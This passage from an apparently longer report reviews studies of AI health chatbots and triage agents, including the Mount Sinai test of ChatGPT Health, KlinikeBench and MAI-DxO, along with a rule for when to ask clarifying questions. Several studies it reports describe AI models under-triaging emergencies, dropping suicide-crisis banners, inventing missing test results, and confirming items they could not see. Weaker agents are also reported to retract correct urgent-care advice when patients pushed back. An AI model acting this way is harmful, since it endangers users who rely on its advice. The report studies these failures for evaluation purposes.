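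A Chinese trial is the closest thing to a repeat of the Oxford trial with newer models. According to its registry entry (Syfrah, 2025), it set out to enrol 6,360 people to judge 48 short cases with either a search engine or the Chinese model DeepSeek, and it finished in July 2025. Participants answered before and after using their tool, which would show how much the tool changed each person's answer. The Oxford trial did not collect answers beforehand. The registry entry gives no results.

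The exclusion rule in that design could favour DeepSeek. The researchers planned to exclude people who finished in under six minutes with DeepSeek or under three minutes with a search engine. The stricter limit would remove more hurried participants from the DeepSeek group, unless using a chatbot takes that much longer.

### General models without a set task

None of the three models in the Oxford trial was a health product, so the results don't rule out that a chatbot designed to take a history and recommend a level of care would do better.

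A general model can help people who have medical training. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. The cases and the task differed from Oxford's, so comparing the two trials doesn't directly measure the value of training. But medical students are more likely than the public to know which findings to enter and to recognize a plausible diagnosis in the reply, both of which Oxford participants found hard.

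A product could ask untrained users for the findings it needs. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* tested two newer models on the records of 160 patients with low back pain. Given only the main complaint, ChatGPT 5.1 triaged 75.6% of cases correctly and DeepSeek 84.4%. When the models also had the answers to a structured questionnaire, ChatGPT reached 93.1% and DeepSeek 90.6%. Researchers entered the information, so the study measured how much fuller information improves a model's triage, not whether patients would supply it at home.

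Patients might not mind the extra questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reports a small study of two prototypes, one that answered immediately and one that asked clarifying questions for four turns first. Eight of the ten participants preferred the one that asked questions first.

Hua's group tried a simpler change, repeating their test with a short general instruction telling the models to ask the most important questions first, correct unsafe plans, recommend a level of care and summarize the facts for a clinician. With the instruction, none of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered, and 10 of the 12 conversations included a summary, compared with none before. But in the vomiting case, only one of the three models asked about long-term illness or medicines in its first reply.

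## The emergency test of ChatGPT Health

In January 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that, unlike the models in the Oxford trial, is meant for health questions. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, tested it within days. In their test, it advised seeing a doctor in a day or two instead of going to hospital at once in about half of its responses to emergencies. Later work showed how much that figure depends on two illnesses and on how the researchers collected its answers.

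### What ChatGPT Health offers

At its launch on January 7, ChatGPT Health was a separate space inside ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), users could connect Apple Health and other wellness apps and, in the United States, their medical records. OpenAI said the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but also said that physicians had helped shape how urgently it encouraged people to see a clinician. A small group of early users had access, and others could join a waiting list.

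ChatGPT could use the connected information only inside that space, but OpenAI later found that people with access had more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT. Since the wider US launch in July, ChatGPT has been able to use connected records in any conversation, though by default it asks for permission first.

### Sixty vignettes and 960 responses

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, started with 30 scenarios from 21 medical specialties. They wrote each scenario twice, once with only symptoms and history and once with added findings such as blood tests and vital signs, which made 60 vignettes. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle such as a lack of insurance, and whether the patient passed on someone else's opinion of the symptoms. Each of these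 four factors had two options, so each vignette had 16 versions, for a total of 960 responses.

Three physicians used medical guidelines to decide how urgent each case was. For half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The other half had a single right answer:

| Right level of care | Vignettes | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% |
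| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 33 of the 64 responses to emergencies (52%), each time advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. It recommended too much care in 83 of the 128 responses to cases that needed only monitoring at home (65%), though it never sent those patients to an emergency department. In an extra test with four textbook emergencies (stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the body's main artery), it gave the right advice in all 128 responses.

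### A man with an asthma attack

In one of the emergencies, a 36-year-old man with asthma was wheezing and had used his inhaler four times without relief. In the version with findings, his blood oxygen was slightly low and he could breathe out at only 62% of the expected speed. His carbon dioxide level was 46, just above normal.

The carbon dioxide is the most worrying of these. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast, which lowers the carbon dioxide in their blood. A raised level suggests that the patient is tiring and no longer moving enough air, which can lead to respiratory failure.

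ChatGPT Health described the carbon dioxide level as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but reasoned that the findings didn't prove immediate respiratory failure and that the man could still speak in full sentences. In 13 of the 16 versions, it advised him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

Many of the earlier errors happened because software or a chatbot lacked a fact. Here the model had the fact and interpreted it correctly, but gave more weight to the man's current condition than to where it was heading. More information would not obviously have helped, though a fixed rule for such red flags might have. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* found a similar fault in a general model tested on Japanese vignettes. The model repeatedly failed to give urgent advice for dangerous combinations of symptoms.

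The other emergency case was a 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes who had early diabetic ketoacidosis (acid build-up in the blood). When the prompt gave only his symptoms, ChatGPT Health sent him to the emergency department in all 16 versions. When the prompt also gave blood results that were only mildly abnormal, ChatGPT Health told him he could wait in five of the 16 responses. In one explanation, it called his normal potassium and creatinine levels reassuring.

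### Reassurance from a friend

For half of the responses, the patient had reported someone else's opinion, such as a friend saying that it was nothing serious or, in some vignettes, raising a false alarm. Among the borderline cases, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with such a remark and in 8 of 240 without one. Just over half of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care.

Ramaswamy and colleagues report the rise from 3% to 13% as an odds ratio of 11.7, which sounds more alarming. Of the 32 shifts that occurred with a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians had accepted. In the cases with a single right answer, the remarks had no significant effect. The remarks could therefore influence ChatGPT Health, but in this test they seldom did so dangerously.

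Other models may be easier to sway. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave two models the 16 asthma and 16 ketoacidosis versions without findings. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of the asthma versions and 9 of the ketoacidosis versions, and was especially inconsistent when the prompt included someone's opinion.

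### Crisis messages that came and went

When a user describes suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner linking to the American 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. The researchers checked for the banner in 14 vignettes, and it appeared in only four.

One patient, aged 27, had thought of a specific method of suicide. The crisis banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained only his symptoms and history. It appeared in none of the 16 responses when the prompt also contained normal blood results, even though those results did not make his situation any less serious.

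In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk" because they appeared more reliably for patients who had not described a method. That is a strong conclusion to draw from so few vignettes, but a safeguard that normal blood results can switch off is unreliable even if the general pattern does not hold.

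Later tests of ordinary chatbots also found gaps. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 cases, Gemini in 8 and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 4. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots under-triaged an emergency in 23 cases and, when asked, reported high confidence in all of them, so their stated confidence would not have warned the user.

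### Two illnesses behind the 52%

The four emergency vignettes covered only two illnesses, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. Sixteen versions of one case can show how consistently a model misjudges it, but they show very little about other emergencies. Including the 128 responses to textbook emergencies lowers the under-triage rate from 52% (33 of 64) to 17% (33 of 192). Neither percentage estimates how often real users would get bad advice, because the researchers chose the cases. The test more firmly shows that ChatGPT Health nearly always misjudged this asthma attack and sometimes misjudged mild ketoacidosis.

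Doctors may also disagree about the asthma case. A physician who reviewed it for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the emergency department was the only defensible answer. But Ashwin Ramaswamy says any doctor would send this patient to an emergency room, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). The three physicians in the original study had agreed on the answer, and the raised carbon dioxide supports it. The version without findings is more debatable because it lacks the clearest sign of danger.

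### One letter or a full answer

The prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose a letter from A to D using only the information in the message, without asking questions. People don't usually consult a chatbot this way, so the format might have caused some of the errors.

To find out, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the 60 vignettes to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used one basic version of each vignette, without an obstacle or anyone's opinion. They also had the cases rewritten in the words a patient might use, and let the models answer in prose. Two language models then matched each answer to one of the four levels.

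| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Right or acceptable level, all cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Measured under-triage of the emergencies tripled under more natural conditions, whereas it should have fallen if the artificial format had caused the errors. But every prose answer to a patient-style message that counted as a miss had advised the patient to get care the same day. For ketoacidosis without blood results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The scale has no level for that advice, so it counted as "within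 24–48 hours".

Such advice could get a patient to hospital in time, and the reviewing physician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe. But it depends on the patient reading the whole plan and carrying it out. Participants in the Oxford trial often failed to use the chatbot's correct suggestion when making their own decision, and a plan with several conditions is easier to lose track of than "go now".

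A model can also choose the wrong letter even when it gives good advice in prose. In a smaller test with a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the letter for emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts but recommended emergency care in all 25 of its prose answers. The answer format can therefore raise or lower the measured error rate.

These results don't show what ChatGPT Health would have written in prose, because Fraile Navarro's team couldn't get access to it. Their 17% also isn't directly comparable with the original 52%, since they used only the basic version of each emergency. ChatGPT Health missed just one of those four basic versions, but that result overstates how well it did. In the asthma case without findings, it chose the emergency department in only one of the 16 versions, the basic one.

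### Whether follow-up questions would have helped

According to Medical Economics, an OpenAI spokesperson objected that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The spokesperson added that few people had access at the time and that work on safety was continuing. The point about access matters less now that the feature is open to adults across the United States.

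The first point has some support. In Fraile Navarro's test, 60% of the prose answers to patient-style messages made their advice conditional on information the model didn't have, and 37% included a question for the patient, but the test provided no replies. The researchers call a test with scripted patient replies the most important missing experiment in this field. *CARE-Bench* (2026) likewise argues that a single message can't show whether a system changes its advice as the patient reveals more.

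Asking questions would probably have helped less in the asthma case with findings, where the model already had the carbon dioxide level and interpreted it correctly. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was, if anything, too easy, because the vignettes were clear and complete while real users leave things out. In a conversation, the model can get those missing facts only if it asks for them and waits for the answers, which newer models often failed to do in the test by Hua and colleagues.

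### Newer models

The Mount Sinai test ran from January 9 to 11 on a small model, gpt-5-mini, which OpenAI has since replaced. OpenAI says in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it gave to free users, is better at recognizing when someone may need urgent care and at asking for relevant context.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) independently tested three chatbots on breathing problems, where ChatGPT Health had done worst. In July, the chatbots were given 150 patient-style questions and allowed to answer in prose. Respiratory physicians judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Of the 50 questions that called for immediate emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%.

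The drop from 52% to 8% suggests that missing half of emergencies is not typical of newer models, but it doesn't measure how much ChatGPT Health improved, because this study used ordinary ChatGPT and different questions from Mount Sinai's. Four missed emergencies out of 50 would still be a serious problem for a service that millions of people use. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 each question twice, the physicians found its two answers clinically consistent only 94% of the time, so the answer a user gets depends partly on chance.

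A low rate of missed emergencies can also come from excessive caution. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice Using Prompts*, models given an ordinary prompt identified both emergencies every time, but only 13% of the cases that patients could manage at home. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy across six models, but half of its cases were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50% without missing an emergency.

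### What a connected record adds

The Mount Sinai results give a first hint of how records might affect ChatGPT Health's advice. When the prompt included test results and vital signs, its accuracy rose from 54.6% to 77.9%, largely because it recommended fewer needless appointments. For example, it told a young man with a sore throat to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 13 of 16 responses. When the prompt also included a negative strep test and a normal white blood cell count, it told him to stay at home every time. In the emergencies, it under-triaged slightly more often with such findings than without them (56% against 47%), though this difference could easily be due to chance.

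Those findings were also recent, and the researchers had put them in the prompt. The assistant can learn from a medical record that a man has asthma, but the record won't contain his carbon dioxide level during tonight's attack.

*Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (Sayres, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the usefulness of records more directly. The Google team matched 2,257 health questions with 1,945 real records, with patients' identities removed. Gemini 3.0 Flash answered each question with no record, with a short summary of the patient's age, sex, conditions and medicines, and with the full clinical notes, which averaged nearly 13,000 words.

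Clinicians who could see the full record rated the answers to 95 of the questions. On a scale from −1 to 1, average helpfulness rose from 0.13 without a record to 0.53 with the summary and 0.49 with the full notes. Safety and accuracy ratings did not improve significantly, partly because they were already high without a record.

The researchers designed the summary, which averaged about 270 words, to contain what a user could fairly easily tell a chatbot. By the clinicians' ratings, it helped as much as the full notes. An assistant that asked about age, long-term illnesses and medicines might therefore gain much of what a connected record offers, if users know the answers.

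Longer records also gave the model more opportunities to make mistakes. An automated check found errors about time in 2.8% of answers based on the summary and 5.7% of those based on the full notes. For example, the model treated discontinued medicines as current, and it answered a question about care after a skin biopsy using a biopsy from three years earlier. Such errors fell by 98% when the researchers had the model revise its faulty answers, but that figure comes from the same automated check.

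Other errors came from gaps in the record. One patient asked about mammogram results that weren't in the summary, and the model invented some. With the full notes, it correctly replied that the results were missing. In other cases it gave recommendations without noting that the record lacked an allergy history or recent test results.

A record can also lead the model to cover too few possible causes. When asked how to treat skin redness, it gave only explanations that fitted the conditions on file. Clinicians flagged this answer as potentially harmful because it left out other causes and didn't tell the patient to see a doctor. Wrong or missing codes in the record, like those that caused errors in QRISK2, could make this problem worse.

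### Agents that had the record and didn't use it

An assistant also has to recognize when the record matters. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents, which can answer questions and also carry out tasks such as booking appointments and requesting refills. The researchers, who work for Amazon, had each of ten models hold 1,200 conversations with simulated patients. Every agent had the patient's details and medicines from the start but had to find out what was wrong through conversation.

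The agents reliably escalated obvious emergencies but did worse when a patient with a complicated history asked for something routine. Many processed a refill or changed a pharmacy without asking how the patient was or checking the request against the patient's medicines and illnesses. Triage was adequate in 32% of conversations for the weakest models and 88% for the strongest.

The best models sometimes used the record well. GPT-5.5, for instance, declined to request a beta-blocker, a heart drug that can narrow the airways, for a patient with asthma. But the same model screened some patients carefully and acted too soon with others.

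The simulated patient's manner affected the results more than any other feature the researchers varied. Triage was worst with patients who were terse, sceptical or stoic. GPT-5.5's average score was 0.79 points lower on a five-point scale with its worst patient type than with its best. Having the record did not make up for what these patients left out. The weakest agents sometimes withdrew correct advice to seek urgent care when the patient objected.

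The two language models that scored the conversations were also among the ten being tested, and they took the top two places overall. Their scores may be biased towards their own style of answer. But on average they scored triage more strictly than clinicians did, so the pass rates may be too low by a doctor's standards.

If the feverish man without a spleen asks about his fever, a connected record that lists his operation could make a great difference. But if he says he has flu and asks the assistant only to move tomorrow's appointment, it may just move it.

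## When an assistant should ask, assume or decline

Asking about past operations before rescheduling any appointment would annoy almost everyone and help very few. But an assistant that never asks will sometimes give ordinary flu advice to a man who has no spleen and may need urgent care. An assistant therefore has to decide which missing facts to ask about and what to do about the rest.

### Five responses to a missing fact

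Suppose someone with a headache asks how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) they can take in a day. The usual limit for a healthy adult is eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours, spread out over the day. Many cold and flu remedies also contain paracetamol, and an overdose can cause fatal liver damage. The user hasn't said whether they are taking such a remedy.

| Response | What the assistant might write |
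|---|---|
| Ask | Have you taken anything else today, such as a cold or flu remedy? |
| Answer for each possibility | If you've taken nothing else, up to eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours. If you've taken a cold remedy, check the label and count any paracetamol in it towards that limit. |
| State an assumption and answer | Assuming you're a healthy adult and haven't taken a cold or flu remedy, up to eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours. |
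| Give only what holds in every case | Don't take more than the packet allows, and don't take two products that contain paracetamol. |
| Decline | I can't tell you a safe amount, but a pharmacist can. |

An assistant that asks a question can fit its advice to the person, provided they can answer it. Many people don't know what is in their cold remedy, so it is better to ask about the remedy than about paracetamol.

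Giving an answer for each possibility saves the user from having to reply to a question first. It also helps people who know a fact but don't realize it matters. "If you've had your spleen removed, go to hospital now" would work for the feverish man if he read that far. But the possibilities multiply quickly. Three yes-or-no facts give eight combinations, and the user has to find the one that applies.

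A stated assumption is a default value that the user can see. Unlike a patient with a QRISK2 score, a user who reads "assuming you haven't taken a cold remedy" can object. The assumption has to name the specific fact, because "assuming you have no relevant conditions" is little help to someone who doesn't know which conditions are relevant.

Advice that holds in every case is safe but often adds little to what is on the packet. Declining is sometimes the worst option for the user, even though it is the safest for the assistant's record. The software at Cedars-Sinai Connect can withhold its advice because a physician is about to see the patient, but someone who asks a chatbot at two in the morning may have nobody else to ask and may guess if it declines. Declining makes most sense when a wrong answer could do serious harm, neither the user nor the assistant can find out the missing fact, and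 the assistant can name someone who can.

### A rule for asking

A simple rule can help with the choice. Ask when

chance that the fact changes the advice × harm avoided × chance of a usable answer > cost of the question.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance the missing fact would change the advice, that the right advice would then avoid 100 units of harm, and that 80% of users would give a usable answer. Asking would avoid an average of 0.05 × 100 × 0.8 = 4 units of harm. If the user's lost time and patience count as 1 unit of harm, the assistant should ask. If the chance were only 0.5%, asking would avoid an average of 0.4 units, and the assistant should not ask.

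The harm avoided should include only the harm that would remain after the best reply the assistant could give without asking. If a clear warning about cold remedies would already prevent 80 of the 100 units, a question could prevent only the other 20. The question would then be worth 0.05 × 20 × 0.8 = 0.8 units, and the warning alone would be the better choice.

The rule favours a few questions about serious risks because harm varies far more than the effort of answering a question. Liver failure may be thousands of times worse than a mild stomach upset, but a question about either takes a few seconds to answer. A fact with only a 0.5% chance of mattering is still worth asking about if the harm is 1,000 units, since 0.005 × 1,000 × 0.8 is again 4.

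Each further question also tends to burden people more than the last, because they lose patience. Suppose an assistant has five possible questions, with benefits of 6, 4, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.4 units, and the burden is 1 unit for the first question asked, 2 for the second, 3 for the third, and so on. It should stop after the first two, because the third would add less benefit than burden.

In an obvious emergency, the rule is to give advice before asking questions. If someone describes crushing chest pain and can't breathe, hardly any answer would change the advice to call an ambulance, and waiting for an answer could be dangerous.

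### Where the numbers could come from

Health records, surveys or past conversations could be used to estimate the chance that a fact changes the advice, but the estimate has to apply to people who ask that particular question. For example, people asking about paracetamol are probably more likely than average to have a cold, and therefore to be taking a cold remedy. Clinicians could estimate the harm, much as ten obstetricians weighted staff actions by importance in the Leeds antenatal trial. The burden of asking could be estimated partly from the share of users who abandon a conversation after a question.

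Developers can measure how often users give usable answers by watching them use the assistant, and the rate can vary widely. In the first of the small Google studies in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, all ten participants answered questions from a prototype that asked before it advised. In the second, only one in ten directly answered the assistant's questions. The researchers attributed this largely to long replies with inconsistently placed questions, which one participant took for "rhetorical questions". The two studies also covered somewhat different health topics, so the format of the replies may not explain the whole difference.

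In the earlier example, if the chance of a usable answer falls from 80% to 10%, the value of the question falls from 4 units to 0.5, and it is no longer worth asking. Moving the question to where people will see it might make it worthwhile again. Google's final prototype kept its questions in the main column and its answer so far in a second column. The 130 people who compared it with an ordinary chatbot found it more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference for which to use next time.

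All these inputs are rough, and a tenfold error in any of them could turn the 4 into 0.4. The rule is therefore more useful for ranking possible questions than for deciding borderline cases. Letting a model estimate the probabilities during the conversation would also be risky, because AMIE's confidence in its diagnoses had no link to their accuracy. Clinicians could rank the questions for common complaints in advance, which would produce something close to a structured history, but the model would have to rely on its own judgement for unusual requests.

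### How well models ask

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is a set of test conversations about health, most of them synthetic, and physicians wrote scoring criteria for each one. One of its seven themes is context-seeking, which *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, describes as noticing that key information is missing and seeking the most informative context.

HealthBench is still difficult for recent models. HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 conversations on which the best models originally scored below 32%. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reports 41.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32.0% for Claude Opus 5, both without extended reasoning. On HealthBench Professional, a newer version based on clinicians' chats, they scored 59.1% and 57.8%. Each score combines all the themes, so a model could do well overall and still ask poor questions.

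The scores also depend on whether the test adjusts for answer length. Before the adjustment, the two models scored almost the same on HealthBench Hard, at 38.6% and 38.3%. A long answer can meet more of the physicians' criteria, so without the adjustment a test like this may undervalue a short reply that asks one good question.

Physicians reviewed 3,500 replies to health conversations for OpenAI, which reports that GPT-5.5 Instant less often failed to seek needed context than its older models or physicians with unlimited time to write their replies. OpenAI doesn't say how often any of them failed. The physicians were also writing a single message, which is a poor measure of how they question a patient in person. Still, the result suggests that newer models ask more readily than the ordinary chatbot in Google's 2025 study, a Gemini 2.5 Flash model that asked a clarifying question in only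 8% of its first replies.

HealthBench scores a model's next reply, so it can't show what happens once the user answers. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KlinikeBench*, tested whole consultations. Clinicians wrote 333 cases, each with a simulated patient, a set of actions such as ordering tests, and a hidden list of topics that the model must ask about. The typical case had four such topics. A topic counted only if the model asked about it, even if the patient volunteered the information. These are some of the results:

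| Model | Required topics raised | Correct diagnosis | Cases with all required actions completed | Cases passed on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.9% | 90.7% | 44.1% | 29.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 87.4% | 39.3% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.8% | 86.2% | 36.6% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.5% | 80.8% | 53.8% | 18.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 87.8% | 29.4% | 13.8% | 8.1% |

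The best models raised about nine in ten of the required topics, and the low pass rates came more from missed actions than from missed questions. But a model with a 90% chance of raising each of four topics would raise all four in only about 66% of cases, assuming the chances are independent. A model can also reach the right diagnosis without asking everything, so a test that scores only the diagnosis would not detect the questions it skipped.

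DeepSeek v4 Pro's results show that asking questions isn't enough to reach the right diagnosis. It raised nearly as many topics as the best models but got fewer than a third of the diagnoses right, compared with 63.9% when it received the patient's history all at once. It seems to have trouble using what it learns during a conversation, although it also skipped most of the required actions. GPT-5.4 scored 12.9 points higher in conversation than with the history alone, perhaps because it could also order tests there.

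Laban and colleagues (2025) had found the same weakness outside medicine. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, they split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code and solving maths problems into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. Performance across 15 models was 39% lower on average than with the full instructions. The models tended to guess at missing details, give a full answer too early, and then stick with it when later messages contradicted the guess. Those models are now old, and the results for GPT-5.4 suggest the weakness is no longer universal.

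Developers can train models to ask more. Fang and colleagues trained a small open model on successful consultations by stronger models, which raised its coverage of the required topics from 39.7% to 77.5%. Further training with rewards improved its diagnoses slightly, though not reliably, and did little to improve its questions. PreA's training on recorded consultations showed that the choice of examples matters too.

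### Microsoft's diagnostic system

The strongest result for a system that chooses its own questions comes from Microsoft's MAI-DxO, described in an October 2026 paper in *Science*. MAI-DxO coordinates several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors. They propose and debate possible diagnoses, and decide what to ask or test next.

The main test in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step diagnostic exercises. The system or physician starts with a short summary. A second language model, the "gatekeeper", holds the rest of the case and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. Each visit and test has a price, so ordering everything is expensive.

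Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the hard cases correctly, while generalist physicians who could consult reference materials diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), adds that the system's costs were a third to a half of the physicians', and that much of the gain in accuracy came from improvements in the underlying models. It also notes that specialists usually handle hard cases like these, and the study did not include any.

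These results leave little doubt that AI can choose informative questions and tests. They are weaker evidence about chatbots used by people at home, who can't order a scan. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish outcomes for patients, and that Microsoft plans a hospital study.

### Simulated patients who answer everything

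The gatekeeper is harder to work with than a real patient in one respect, because it gives no information unless asked. In most other respects it is easier. It can process medical terms, has the whole case file, and never loses a date, skips a question or stops partway through. The case also had a known answer, so somebody had already written down the findings that mattered.

With a simulator that always replies, the chance of a usable answer in the rule for asking is close to 100%, so a question worth 0.5 units with real users who mostly ignore it would be worth 5. If the simulator also doesn't model impatience, asking has almost no downside. A developer who tuned an assistant on such a simulator could end up with one that asks twenty good questions, of which a tired person with a headache answers two. The comparison between MAI-DxO and the physicians is fairer than the percentages themselves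 because both worked with the same gatekeeper.

Simulated patients can be more lifelike than this. In KlinikeBench, clinicians wrote each patient's personality and instructions about what to disclose. Thirty clinicians then rated how gradually and naturally the patients revealed their history, giving them 3.69 out of 5, compared with 3.43 for reference conversations adapted from real records. These ratings show that the conversations read plausibly, but not that the simulated patients leave out the same facts as real ones. In the Oxford trial, simulated patients were a poor guide to which cases people would find hard.

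Which model plays the patient can also change the result. In a smaller test with 50 of the KlinikeBench cases, GPT-6 Astra came first when GPT-5.4 mini played the patient, but two Claude models tied for first when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. The overall order stayed broadly similar, so such tests are better for comparing models than for predicting how well any of them will do with the public.

### Advice on money and other subjects

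Missing background matters outside medicine as well. Suppose someone asks how to invest £5,000 and doesn't mention a £5,000 credit card debt at 25% interest. The debt costs them £1,250 a year, far more than an ordinary investment is likely to earn. Suppose also that one in five people who ask have such a debt, that paying it off would leave them £1,000 better off after a year, and that 80% of them would answer a question about debt usefully. Asking is then worth an average of 0.2 × £1,000 × 0.8 = £160 per person. These numbers are invented too, but a question would have to be very tiresome to outweigh that benefit.

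*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu et al., 2025) measured how much knowing a user's background improves the safety of a model's replies. Its benchmark, PENGUIN, has 14,000 scenarios in seven sensitive areas, each with and without the user's background. Adding the background raised safety scores by 43.2% across six models. Some facts helped much more than others, and a system that chose which ones to ask for improved scores by up to 31.6% with an average of 2.7 questions. This is good support for asking a few well-chosen questions, though the scores are ratings of written replies and don't measure how much harm the advice would have done.

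People who evaluate advice may also miss its risks if they know nothing about the user. In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, Kempermann and colleagues (2025) collected advice on health and finance from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Evaluators rated the same replies with and without information about the user. For highly vulnerable users, safety scores averaged 5 out of 7 without that information and 3 with it.

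Kempermann and colleagues tested whether more detail from users would help. They added the details that people said they would disclose, and the ratings did not improve significantly. As in the Oxford trial, an assistant that waits for users to volunteer the right facts will often not get them.

An assistant can also raise a missing point without asking about it. *PROPER Agents* (Kaur, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lists considerations the user hasn't mentioned, selects a fixed number of them, and works them into the reply with at most one clarifying question. The researchers tested it on medical, shopping and programming requests, with GPT-5 scoring the replies from 0 to 5. With one small model, the average score rose from 2.93 to 4.03 for medical requests and from 3.12 to 4.29 for shopping. The gain was smaller for programming contests, from 2.24 to 2.84, because the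 task descriptions already include most of what matters.

The scoring rewarded replies for covering unmentioned considerations, which is what the system was built to do, so the gains probably overstate the benefit to users. The selection step favours considerations that resemble those in past successful conversations and that don't overlap with each other. It has no separate term for harm, so it could drop a rare but deadly possibility in favour of a common, trivial one.

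### Help in the middle of a task

Sometimes the user can see the fact the assistant is missing. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (Bali, Arakawa and colleagues, 2026) studied 73 patients, average age 72, who were having skin cancer surgery. While they waited for surgeons to close the wound, the patients practised a 14-step dressing routine on a mock wound. They wore a smartwatch and could talk to a voice assistant that a researcher secretly operated.

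The patients asked 171 questions, of which 160 needed a reply. The answers to 67 of those (41.9%) were not in the written procedure, because they depended on what the patient was holding, what the dressing looked like or what the patient had already done. When one patient asked, "Is this the tape?", the assistant could not see the item because it had no camera.

Two researchers, one of them a medical professional, wrote model replies using only the information the assistant had. They asked the patient for clarification in only four cases. In 36 cases they described the object so that the patient could identify it, and in five others they gave a test the patient could apply, such as checking that the dressing completely covers the wound.

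Bali and colleagues propose choosing between four kinds of reply according to what the assistant and the patient can each find out. If the assistant knows that the object is the tape, it should say so. If it knows only what the tape looks like, it can describe it. If it doesn't know which object the patient means, it can ask what is written on the label. If neither of them can tell, it should admit that and suggest asking at the next visit. Describing the tape is similar to answering for each possibility, and it spares someone with wet hands an extra exchange.

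Language models often failed to make these distinctions. When seven models answered the same questions, on average 68% of the replies contained an error. Giving the models the full procedure and a handout on wound care reduced this to 55%. But adding the procedure also caused 35 replies to move on to a later step before the patient had finished the current one, and prevented this mistake in only seven. The procedure listed the later steps, but the models had no information about how far the patient had got.

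The researchers then told six models not to guess what they couldn't see, and to describe, give a test or ask instead. On average, 47.5% of replies still contained an error, and the lowest rate for any model was 28.1%. Some of the errors were ordinary medical mistakes, such as insisting that a particular side of a dressing must face the wound when either would do. GPT-4o graded the replies, and human reviewers checked only a sample. Most of the models were well behind the best of 2026, and a camera would have settled many of the questions. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which couldn't see the packet a patient was holding, confirmed that it appeared to be the Vaseline and told the patient to open it.

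## Which clinical safeguards work for general assistants

A nurse with that patient could have read the label on the packet. Clinical safeguards usually rely on someone like that nurse or on an institution that keeps records and can call patients back. The table compares the safeguards from the earlier cases.

| Safeguard | What it achieved | What it depended on | Does a general assistant have that? | Verdict |
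|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured questions | With the Leeds forms alone, correct first diagnoses rose 11 points from baseline | A known complaint, and staff who asked every question | Partly; it has to recognize the complaint, and users can skip questions | Carries over with changes |
| Labelled partial results | NHS Health Checks can give a "limited" QRISK3 score instead of none | Staff who explain the label, and a full score later | No staff, but the reply itself can name the missing fact | Carries over with changes |
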